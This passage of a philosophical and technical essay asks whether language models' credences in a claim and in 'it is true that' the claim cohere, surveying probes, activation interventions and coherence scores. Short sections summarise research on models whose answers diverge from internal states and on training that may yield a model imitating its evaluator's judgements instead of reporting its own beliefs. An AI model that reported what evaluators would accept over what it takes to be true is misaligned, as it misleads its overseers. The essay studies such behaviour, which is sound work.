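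*From Drift to Coherence* reports a related result from having models generate a long sequence of answers to one question. A coherent believer learns nothing about the world from its own guesses, so its credence should show no predictable trend as they accumulate. The models' credences drifted at first and only later settled into a coherent pattern. If the Canberra figures started at 0.90 and 0.70 and both settled at 0.83 (again invented), the model would end up with a coherent credence, but it would be odd to insist that it had held that credence before the conversation began.

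Evidence for an earlier belief has to come from behaviour before the correction. Suppose that, in fresh conversations and without reasoning, the model accepts bets on Tp that are worth taking only if the probability of Tp is above 0.80, and plans a journey on the assumption that Tp. Then the 0.70 looks like a mistake in one kind of answer. If its bets and plans also reflect 0.70, the reasoning has changed the model's credence.

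The last possibility is that the model corrects itself by recalling Tarski's schema from its training text. This is a legitimate inference, since people also rely on rules they have learned, but it would show a competence tied to the word "true". To test for that, a researcher could stipulate in the prompt that "it is blick that p" holds in exactly the cases where p does, then ask whether it is blick that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A model that only recites what it has read about truth would have no text about "blick" to recite. The researcher should also ask whether most people know that Canberra is the capital, which does not follow from p. A model that gives 0.90 to that as well, straight after giving 0.90 to p, is probably copying its earlier answer.

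## Identifying beliefs by internal representations

A model that answers p and Tp differently may have one internal state about the capital of Australia and report it in two ways, or it may have two states. Questions, bets and rewordings test this only through the model's outputs. A researcher with a copy of the network can also record and change its activations. On this approach, p and Tp are one belief if the network processes both through the same state, however different the sentences look.

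### Attitudes in activations and weights

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out a research programme of this kind. Propositional interpretability explains a system's mechanisms in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs and goals. Many researchers try to find out which concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, are active in a network. Chalmers argues that they also need to find propositions, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "kill humans" or in one that represents "don't kill humans". He argues that they need to find attitudes too, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

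Attitudes can be occurrent (active at the moment) or dispositional (usually inactive but available). A sleeping person believes dispositionally that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, Chalmers expects occurrent attitudes to be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. A model's dispositional beliefs would therefore be present in every conversation, but its occurrent judgements can differ between conversations. When a model's verdict depends on the prompt, Chalmers thinks the model is, on the face of it, making different judgements at different times.

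His long-term aim is thought logging, a system that lists another system's attitudes as they occur. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q. One remedy is to log only occurrent attitudes. Such a log could contain p without Tp, but this failure of closure would be harmless, since nobody actively thinks of everything that follows from a thought.

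The log also needs a rule for when two entries have the same content. Chalmers starts from the common view that propositions are structured, but also allows contents to be sets of possible worlds or spatial structures like a mouse's internal map. If contents were sets of worlds, p and Tp would count as the same entry.

### Information and use

Chalmers finds that most philosophical theories of what gives a state its content rely on information, use or both. On an information-based theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions. For example, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is present. On a use-based theory, a state's content depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories handle those concepts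 better but often leave the content indeterminate.

A state that correlates with p correlates equally well with Tp, so the information it carries can't distinguish the two. The way the model uses the state might distinguish them, if the state raised the model's credence in p without affecting its credence in Tp. A researcher therefore has to intervene in the network, as well as look for correlations, to find two separate contents.

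One of Chalmers's examples combines the two methods. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect from its activations whether a square such as e4 held a black tile. The probes succeeded, so the activations carried that information. The researchers then changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network made moves that suited a white tile, which is good evidence that it was using the state the probes had found.

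### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also look for beliefs inside the network. People who bet on their beliefs stand to gain by being right, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. A bet offered in a prompt may therefore be just another way of wording a question. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in the network, and can start it again from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like:

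- Accuracy: what a researcher reads from the state should mostly be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings should be consistent, or obey the laws of probability if they are credences. They should cover logical combinations of sentences and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across subject areas.
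- Use: the model should use the state to produce its output, in a role suited to belief.

The coherence requirement could settle the Canberra question by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein want "the cup is to the right of the dog" to get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If adding "it is true that" to p also preserves its meaning, then readings of 0.90 for p and 0.70 for "it is true that p" (Tp) are evidence against having found a belief. Applied strictly, the requirement would reclassify every apparent failure of closure between p and Tp as an absence of belief.

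Herrmann and Levinstein do not apply the coherence requirement strictly. A state can meet each of their requirements to a greater or lesser degree, and they point out that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. A state that gave coherent readings for thousands of sentences but failed on truth-ascriptions would still be largely belief-like. A set of full beliefs that contains p but lacks Tp is also consistent. So the requirement excludes a believer whose states conflict about nearly everything, but it allows local non-closure.

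Using coherence to choose a probe causes more trouble. Suppose one probe gives 0.90 for p and 0.70 for Tp, and another gives 0.85 for both. A researcher who picks the second probe because it is coherent cannot cite its readings as evidence that the model's beliefs are closed.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes using coherence as a training target, with several probes and several related events. On this proposal, a model's beliefs, when they exist, come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If the probes remain incoherent after training, the model may have no beliefs about those events, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics. A third possibility is that the model has beliefs that are not closed. To leave that possibility open, a researcher should select the probe without using truth-ascriptions, based on its accuracy, its use and its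 coherence on other kinds of sentences.

### Probes that failed on "not"

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a reading between 0 and 1. The learned weights define a truth direction, and moving the activations along it raises the reading. The probe receives only the activations, as *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains, so it can succeed only if they contain something that distinguishes true statements from false ones, which could be something other than truth.

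In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements and achieved high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, while guessing would give about 50 per cent. Accuracy dropped even when they gave the probes some training on other negated statements. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth only in sentences without "not".

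Another method from that period, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose readings r⁺ for a statement and r⁻ for its negation make this quantity small on average:

(1 − r⁺ − r⁻)² + min(r⁺, r⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two readings sum to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.50 to everything. The method can use statements whose truth nobody knows, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. But Herrmann and Levinstein found that the method also failed on reworded negations, and they argue that many properties other than truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, satisfy the same constraint.

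A probe trained only on bare claims might similarly give Tp a low reading only because it was never trained on sentences that begin "It is true that". A gap between readings of 0.90 and 0.70 would then result from a fault in the probe.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found more encouraging evidence in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They tested all four requirements using linear probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as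 minimal functionalism, which holds roughly that to have a belief is to have a state that plays the right role. But the Canberra case depends mostly on coherence, and a moderate overall result could come from small errors everywhere or from large errors on a few kinds of sentence.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

A probe might give 0.88 for both p and Tp while the model's answers give 0.90 for p and 0.70 for Tp. This disagreement does not by itself show that the model believes Tp and is hiding it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J.

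| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false statements of fact) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe always did better than the model's answers, but seldom because the model was confident of a wrong answer while the probe was confident of the right one. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deception", without attributing any intention to the model. It was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. More often, the model answered confidently while the probe was unsure, or each was better on different questions. The probes were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Where averaging the model's answers with the probe's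 improved on the probe alone, the model's answers must have contained information that the probe lacked.

Part of the probes' advantage came from their training examples, which the model did not have when it answered. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on questions and answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. They also used a single prompt format per experiment, and current models are far more capable, so the proportions probably no longer hold. A reading of 0.88 for Tp and an answer of 0.70 are both above 0.50, so poor calibration of the answers would be enough to explain the difference.

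### A procedure for the Canberra case

The following procedure combines a probe with an intervention.

1. Record the activations while the model processes each of the two Canberra questions in its own conversation, at several layers.
2. Train a probe on thousands of other claims, true and false, including negations and sentences with long openings. Leave out truth-ascriptions, because a probe with labelled examples of them would learn to correct for the very drop that the test is meant to detect.
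3. Compare the probe's readings for p, Tp and a paraphrase of p.
4. Shift the state for p along the probe's truth direction and measure the change in the model's assent credence for both p and Tp.

If the readings in step 3 are 0.88 and 0.87 but the answers give 0.90 and 0.70, the drop probably arises between the state and the answer, as it would if the model tended to give cautious answers. Readings of 0.88 and 0.69 would suggest that the state itself differs. Probe readings are indirect evidence in either case, so *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds its measure on calibrated probes, treats them as estimates.

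Changing the activations in one conversation has no effect on another, so in step 4 the researcher has to make the change in each. Both questions end with the words "the capital of Australia", so the researcher can find the state for p in the plain question and make the same change at the same words in the other. The table gives possible results for a change that lowers the answer to p by 2 on the logit scale.

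| Result | Answer to p | Answer to Tp | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90 | 0.70 | |
| Both answers move | 0.55 | 0.24 | One state |
| Only the answer to p moves | 0.55 | 0.70 | Two states |

The model uses one state for p and Tp if the answers move together, and two if only one moves. In the second row of results, the answers fall by 0.35 and 0.46, but both fall by 2 on the logit scale, which is better for this comparison.

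Two controls are necessary. The first checks whether the change makes the model more likely to answer "no" to any question. The researcher can state the Canberra claim in a prompt, shift the activations there, and then ask about the capital of Canada. The answer should stay roughly the same. The second control is a change of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance may affect the answers.

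Even if both answers change, the model might have a state for p and infer a separate state for Tp from it. Repeating step 4 at later layers could reveal a point where a change affects only the answer about Tp. The state changed there might be a second belief or a cautious habit. A second belief would be more likely if the change also affected bets and plans that depend on Tp.

A researcher could also alter the weights, where Chalmers places dispositional beliefs. He describes an experiment in which researchers edited a middle layer of a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Suppose a similar edit made a model name Sydney as Australia's capital. If its answer to Tp also fell, that would be fairly good evidence of a single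 dispositional belief. If its answer to Tp stayed at 0.70, the edit might have been too narrow, as the Eiffel Tower edit was.

The closest existing experiment seems to be in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, which studies how models distinguish belief from reality. It reports that three models use the same slot for the value in both cases, and that a separate mechanism, the router, selects which case the question is about. Moving the slot's contents from one case to the other shifted the readout by 87 to 95 per cent of the full distance, compared with a baseline of 3 per cent. Swapping the router's state shifted it by at most 16 per cent. If p and Tp worked like this, they would share one stored value, and the mismatch would come from whatever part of the network directs each question to it. But p and Tp cannot differ in the way belief and reality can,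 so the experiment demonstrates a method but doesn't let us predict what it would find for Canberra.

### Similar vectors and the grain of content

Comparing the activations for p and Tp directly would be much easier. A network's activations at one point form a vector, or list of numbers. A common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

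An invented example shows why this does not work. Each sentence has three numbers, of which the first two reflect its wording and the third reflects whether it is true.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with p |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | (10, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | (10, 0, −1) | 0.98 |
| Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens | (0, 10, 1) | 0.01 |

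The negation is almost identical to p by this measure, and the German translation is almost unrelated. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and wording may not dominate them this much. But Tp contains nearly all the words of p, so the two vectors could be very similar whatever the model believes. Probes can pick up wording too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the readings of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

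Intervention avoids this problem, but the researcher must decide how closely two answers have to move together to count as having the same content. Suppose the same change lowers the answer to p by 2.0 on the logit scale, the answer to Tp by 1.7 and the answer to "Does Australia's parliament sit in Canberra?" by 1.4. If the researcher tolerates differences of up to 0.7, all three questions have the same content, but if the tolerance is 0.2, each has a different content. The tolerance therefore determines how finely the method divides contents, and a strict enough one would give every wording its own content.

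With an intermediate limit of 0.4, p has the same content as Tp, and Tp has the same content as the claim about parliament, but p and the claim about parliament differ in content. Sameness of content cannot work like that, because if A has the same content as B, and B has the same content as C, then A has the same content as C.

Variation due to wording gives a less arbitrary limit. If harmless paraphrases of p moved by between 1.6 and 2.1, a movement of 1.7 for Tp would be no reason to count a second content. This assumes that the paraphrases share a content, which the most fine-grained theories deny. Activations can show how a network treats sentences already classed as equivalent, but they cannot determine which sentences should be classed that way.

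### Truth directions and irrelevant context

Schouten and colleagues came closer to the Canberra procedure by measuring how one statement affects a probe's reading for another. They used two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One prompt says that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of a picture, and that it is also correct to say "The children are wet". Every test statement was therefore a truth-ascription, and the probes read the activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect".

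Relevant premises moved the probes' readings in the expected direction, but irrelevant text moved them about as far. On school science questions, one probe for the smaller Llama model gave answers an average reading of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after premises that supported the answer, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. On average, unrelated premises moved the readings 0.90 times as far as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved them 1.04 times as far. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe with premises present, both ratios fell to between 0.5 and 0.6.

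These results make it hard to interpret a difference between the probe's readings for p and Tp, because the added words "it is true that" could change the reading whatever they mean. The readings therefore need the same control as the answers, which is p preceded by irrelevant text of similar length.

Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the larger Llama model. They moved the activations for the premises along the truth direction towards falsity, then took new probe readings for the statements that came after them. The readings fell for supported statements and rose for contradicted ones, as expected if the model uses its assessment of a premise to assess a conclusion. The largest change was about ten percentage points, so the truth direction seems to account for some of the inference, though probably not all of it. Because they measured the effect with a probe and not from the model's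 answers, someone applying the Canberra procedure would still have to show that changing the state for p affects what the model says about Tp.

### True statements among invented ones

Context can also make a model stop accepting statements that it previously accepted. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework for measuring this, called P-StaT, and applies it to 21 open models. The statements covered city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. They included true statements, false statements, fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and synthetic ones about things invented for the study ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

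In the behavioural test, the model first judged true statements without any context. It then judged the same statements after a list of 100 fictional or synthetic ones, which stood in for things to be treated as true. A retraction is a true statement that the model called true before but not after:

retraction rate = number of retractions / number of true statements accepted at first

A model that first accepted 400 true statements and then stopped calling 220 of them true would have a behavioural retraction rate of 0.55. Rates often exceeded 0.5, and synthetic statements generally caused more instability than fictional ones. The retracted statements tended to be ambiguous or involve technical terms and obscure concepts, which suggests that a model would be less likely to retract a familiar claim about Canberra than most others.

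A high retraction rate is evidence of unstable assent, but only weak evidence about closure. The models could answer that a statement was true, false, or neither true nor false, and Dies and colleagues counted either of the last two as a retraction. A model that switched to "neither" stopped affirming the statement but did not deny it. The test also never presents p on its own, because every prompt asks whether a statement is correct.

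In the probe version of P-StaT, the researchers relabelled the fictional or synthetic statements as true and retrained the probe. Only the training labels changed, so the model's activations are the same for both probes. A retraction therefore means that the probe's boundary between "true" and "not true" has moved past a statement. This is evidence about how the network arranges true and invented statements, but calling it a change in the model's beliefs would be misleading.

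### Training a model to report its beliefs

Probes would be less necessary if developers could train models to report their beliefs honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee this. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, such as temperature and sunshine, and each question clearly asks for the value of one variable.
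- The model is right about whatever it observes and makes the best possible use of its picture of the world.
- An evaluator rewards the answers that it considers most likely to be true. It makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances.
- The training method depends only on the model's behaviour, and it may produce any model that performs optimally in the training circumstances.

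Under these assumptions, training may produce a model that gives the answers the evaluator would consider correct, instead of an honest model, which gives the answers it considers most probable. The two behave identically during training, so they earn the same rewards. For example, developers might train a model to judge computer code using an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The model could learn to predict whether the code works, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. Its answers would differ between the two cases only for code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

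The theorem shows that such training is not guaranteed to succeed, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. A companion theorem shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, every model that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator.

Assuming that a model makes perfect use of its picture of the world comes close to assuming logical omniscience, and it rules out the Canberra mismatch. Both p and Tp concern the value of one variable, the capital of Australia, so such a model would give them equal credence. A real model could have the mismatch and still be honest by this definition, because with credences of 0.90 and 0.70, Canberra is the most probable value in both cases and "yes" is the honest answer to both questions.

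Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on interpretability to future work, so the theorem does not rule out probes. But a probe trained on human-labelled statements faces a similar ambiguity, because it may learn to detect either what is true or what the labellers would call true. To tell which it has learned, researchers would need claims that most people get wrong but specialists have settled beyond reasonable doubt.

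## Scoring beliefs that are not closed under logic

A researcher might use a model's answers, its bets or a probe to measure credences of 0.90 in p and 0.70 in Tp. With any of these methods, comparing models requires deciding how bad such a pair is. The standard scores assume that believers see every logical consequence of what they believe, so these scores penalize any difference between the two credences. Researchers can relax that assumption, but if they drop it completely, any credences meet the standard.

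### Accuracy in every possible case

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that philosophers now use for credences. The Brier score is the sum, over all statements, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. The table compares the Canberra credences with a pair that splits the difference.

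| Credences in p and Tp | Score if both are true | Score if both are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The second pair scores better by 0.02 in both cases, so a believer could work out that it is more accurate without looking at a map. One set of credences dominates another if it scores better in every possible case. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Every set that breaks those laws is dominated by one that obeys them, and no set that obeys them is dominated. Joyce concluded that it is irrational to keep credences when others are certain to be more accurate.

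Dominance gives little guidance about which credences to adopt instead. The pairs of equal credences that dominate 0.90 and 0.70 lie between about 0.78 and 0.81. A model that raised its credence in Tp to 0.90 would be coherent, but its new pair would not dominate the old one, because it would score worse, at 1.62, if both statements were false. Hofweber and colleagues would call a model trained only to predict text arational, so its score would describe it without showing that it had broken any norm.

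The argument covers only possible cases, and that restriction assumes omniscience. Suppose we add the impossible case in which p is true and Tp is false. The original credences score 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50 there, and the matching pair scores 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The matching pair is now worse in one of the three cases, so it no longer dominates.

No other pair of credences scores at least as well as the original pair in all three cases. To show this, we can weight the case where both statements are true by 0.70, the case where both are false by 0.10, and the impossible case, where p is true and Tp is false, by 0.20. Average squared error is lowest when each credence equals the total weight of the cases where its statement is true. These totals are 0.90 for p and 0.70 for Tp, which are the original credences, and their average score is 0.30. Any other pair has a higher average, so it must score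 worse in at least one case.

### Sure loss and de Finetti's theorem

Bets lead to the same result. Suppose a believer has credence 0.90 in p and 0.70 in Tp, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true. A bettor sells the believer a ticket on p for 0.90 and buys one on Tp for 0.70, so the believer pays a net 0.20. If both statements are true, the payments cancel out, and if both are false, neither ticket pays, so the believer loses 0.20 either way. The believer would gain 0.80 only if p were true and Tp false, which is impossible.

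The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that credences allow no sure loss exactly when they fit some probability distribution. His theorem also has a geometrical form. Write each case as a list of truth values, so that (1, 1) is the case where p and Tp are both true. Credences are coherent relative to a set of cases v₁, …, vₘ if they are a weighted average of them:

(cr(p), cr(Tp)) = λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ

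where the weights λ are at least 0 and sum to 1. All such averages together form the convex hull of the cases. On a graph with the credence in p on one axis and the credence in Tp on the other, the hull of (1, 1) and (0, 0) is the diagonal line between them. The Canberra pair lies off that line. Adding the impossible case (1, 0) turns the line into a triangle that contains the pair, with the weights 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20.

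| Cases allowed | Coherent credences | 0.90 in p, 0.70 in Tp | 0.70 in p, 0.90 in Tp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true, both false | Equal credences | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| The same, and p without Tp | Any with cr(Tp) no higher than cr(p) | Coherent | Incoherent |
| All four combinations | Any credences | Coherent | Coherent |

De Finetti's theorem applies to each row, but it does not determine which row to use. With only the possible cases, a believer has to be certain of every theorem of logic and can never give a remote consequence less credence than the premise it follows from. If every combination of truth values counts as a case, the standard requires nothing. Even a credence of 0.90 in both p and not-p would be coherent, because one case would make both of them true. (Philosophers who admit impossible worlds as part of a theory of content face the same difficulty.)

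### Cases the believer has not ruled out

A middle way is to let the believer's own knowledge determine the cases. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (first published in 1967), considers someone who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the standard theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

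Hacking replaces logical possibility with possibility for the person. A case stays open until the person knows that logic or arithmetic rules it out. Before doing the computation, someone might leave open all ten values of the digit and have a credence of 0.10 in each. These credences are coherent relative to the ten open cases, although nine are mathematically impossible. After the computation, only one case remains open, and the same credences become incoherent.

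For Canberra, the question is whether the model has ruled out the case where p is true and Tp is not. A researcher can ask it for the probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia but it is not true that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose it gives 0.03. Its credence in p can then exceed its credence in Tp by at most 0.03, because

cr(p) − cr(Tp) ≤ cr(p and not-Tp)

for any coherent credences, even if all four combinations of p and Tp count as cases. The actual gap is 0.20, so 0.17 of it remains unexplained. This test assumes that "and" and "not" work normally, but not that Tp follows from p. A model that gave 0.20 to the odd conjunction would pass, and its credences would match those of a believer who seriously doubts the link between a claim and its truth.

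Some logical uncertainty remains no matter how long a person thinks. In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams gives the example of a sentence like "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction through Tarski's schema. Each step of the argument seems valid, yet a rational person apparently has to reject the conclusion. Someone who responds by doubting the schema has not overlooked anything.

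Williams develops a theory of rational belief, doxastic probabilism, in which logic has no special role. His example gives a good reason not to require the truth schema for all sentences as a condition of coherence. It gives much less reason to doubt the schema for the Canberra claim, which is not about truth. Letting a believer decide which cases are open also risks circularity. If we infer from the gap of 0.20 that the model leaves the odd case open, and then use that case to excuse the gap, no gap could count against the model. The question about the conjunction avoids this because it provides separate evidence.

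### Degrees of incoherence

Another response keeps the strict standard but treats coherence as a matter of degree. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that people cannot be perfectly coherent but can come closer to it, and that doing so can bring some of the benefits of coherence. A natural measure of incoherence is the distance between a believer's credences and the nearest coherent ones.

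Moving the Canberra model's probabilities halfway towards the nearest matching pair, to 0.85 and 0.75, lowers its Brier score from 0.10 to 0.085 if both statements are true, and from 1.30 to 1.285 if both are false. Halving the distance to that pair achieves three quarters of the possible improvement of 0.02, because the avoidable part of the score is the square of that distance. Small departures from coherence therefore reduce accuracy very little.

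A believer who moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences is certain to become more accurate, but many other moves that reduce incoherence do not guarantee this. For example, credences of 0.50 and 0.50 are coherent, but they score 0.50 if Canberra is the capital, five times as much as the incoherent pair. A model that is less incoherent than another is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

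Degrees also do not distinguish hard inferences from easy ones. If the relevant set contains only possible cases, a gap of 0.20 between a premise and a remote theorem counts as much as the same gap between p and Tp, so the cases still have to be chosen carefully.

### Coherence in the limit

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different relaxation in 2016, called logical induction. In it, a program assigns prices to logical and mathematical sentences and revises them every day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell the sentences at those prices. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this is related to avoiding sure loss, but the events are logical statements.

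Suppose the prices of p and Tp stay at 0.90 and 0.70 after the proving process has proved them equivalent. A trader can sell p and buy Tp for a guaranteed profit of 0.20 a day. If the gap lasted forever, the profits would grow without limit, so the criterion implies that the gap eventually disappears. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge and that the limiting prices are coherent. They also prove that if a simple program can list a sequence of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach 1 promptly, even if proving them takes far longer. A price of about 0.10 for each possible value is reasonable for remote digits of π that no efficient method can predict. Logical induction therefore describes a believer who learns logic over time and need not know it all at the start.

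However, the guarantee allows any gap to last for any finite time. After 10,000 days at 0.20 a day, the trader has made 2,000, which is still finite. The criterion therefore does not determine whether a gap of 0.20 is acceptable today. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that satisfies it but is far too slow for practical use. A language model with fixed weights also does not revise its credences daily. Additional reasoning could be treated as additional days, but nobody has shown that any language model's answers then satisfy the criterion.

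### A declared list of inferences

A researcher can state in advance which inferences a model has to respect. The cases are then all assignments of truth values to the tested sentences that obey those inferences. If the list contains only the equivalence of p and Tp, the cases are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the researcher assumes nothing about the rest of logic.

A finite list of inferences also avoids part of the difficulty with long chains. Suppose A₁ leads to A₅₀₀ through 499 obvious steps, and the list contains each step but not the direct inference from A₁ to A₅₀₀. If the test includes only A₁ and A₅₀₀, their credences can take any values. If it also includes the 498 sentences in between, the credence in A₅₀₀ must be at least as high as the credence in A₁. The result therefore depends on the sentences tested as well as the inferences listed, and a report has to state both.

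Andrews proposes a measure that can use such a list. It is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee for each unit of total stake:

L = max over stakes b of the bettor's lowest profit in any case

where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best values of quantities subject to linear limits, can compute this efficiently from the credences and the list of cases. L is zero exactly when the credences are coherent relative to those cases. For Canberra, the best strategy stakes half a unit on each statement, so L is 0.10, half the loss from the two full-size bets.

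L can also be described without betting, as the smallest ε such that changing each credence by at most ε can make them all coherent. This follows from a standard result about linear programs, which pairs every maximum with a matching minimum. For Canberra, lowering 0.90 and raising 0.70 by 0.10 each makes both credences 0.80, and no smaller change makes them equal.

L therefore measures the size of the worst fault, not how common faults are. A model with one gap of 0.20 among a thousand pairs has the same L as a model with a thousand such gaps. The root-mean-square (RMS) distance is the square root of the average squared change needed to reach the nearest coherent credences. It is 0.10 for the Canberra pair alone, but falls to about 0.004 if the test adds a thousand sentences whose credences need no change. A researcher could therefore hide a serious gap by adding easy sentences, so it is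 sensible to report both measures.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions, such as that of a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that credences should match across roles. He also counts violations caused by paraphrases, which suits his purpose of evaluating and training models, because an inconsistent answer can do harm whatever its cause. A study of closure also needs to calculate L for a paraphrase, as a comparison. If the credence in the paraphrase is 0.82, as in the earlier invented example, L is 0.04 for p and the paraphrase, compared with 0.10 for p and Tp.

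Andrews reports no results from applying the proposal to language models. He cites work in which consistency between related forecasts predicted how accurate they were, which suggests that coherence measures can be useful even before the facts are known. But he stresses that coherence is not enough. A model with credences of 0.05 in both p and Tp would have an L of zero but still be badly wrong about Australia.

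### When a violation is not incoherence

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports three groups of scores. Structural scores test whether confidence obeys the laws of probability, faithfulness scores whether it stays the same under rewording, and usefulness scores whether it tracks the truth. The paper objects to the usual reliance on calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

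The main tests used one Qwen reasoning model and estimated its confidence in three ways. The model stated a probability, judged whether its answer was true, or answered the same question 16 times. With repeated sampling, the confidence in an answer is the share of the 16 replies that have the same meaning. Confidences in the different answers to one question should sum to 1. The sum was off by an average of 5.055 for stated probabilities and 4.132 for judgements of truth, so the model was often nearly certain of several incompatible answers. The shares from repeated sampling always sum to 1 by construction, so passing this test is not evidence that they are coherent.

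Matta and colleagues test entailment by comparing a question that requires two facts with an easier one that supplies the first fact. Such a pair could be "What is the population of the capital of Australia?" and "What is the population of Canberra?" They count a violation when the model is more confident of its answer to the harder question. With repeated sampling, this happened for 31.0 per cent of questions. Another method produced a rate of only 4.9 per cent, which they attribute to confidences so close to 1 that hardly any difference could appear.

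They describe the 31.0 per cent as failures of the model, but their own framework supports a weaker conclusion, because a violation can come from incoherent beliefs or from a sampling method that misrepresents them. They propose blaming the beliefs only if the method passes the faithfulness tests. Yet under repeated sampling, paraphrasing a question changed the confidence by 0.163 on average. Chance can also produce violations. If a model gave its favourite answer 70 per cent of the time to both questions, the harder question would show higher confidence in about 42 per cent of comparisons based on 16 replies to each.

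Another problem is that the harder question entails the easier one only for a believer who accepts that Canberra is the capital. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital, and knows Sydney's population well, can coherently be confident about the population of the capital and unsure about the population of Canberra. An inference belongs on the list only if it holds in every case that the model could reasonably leave open, including cases where the model is wrong about the facts. The step from p to Tp meets this condition because it holds whichever city is the capital.

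### Nearly coherent credences

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* provides evidence of how far measured credences are from coherence. The stability of a belief P is the share of other statements x, among those the model does not reject, for which the model's credence in P given x stays above the threshold for belief. If this holds for 880 out of 1,000 such statements, the stability of P is 0.88. The researchers estimated stability by applying probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P" in 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025.

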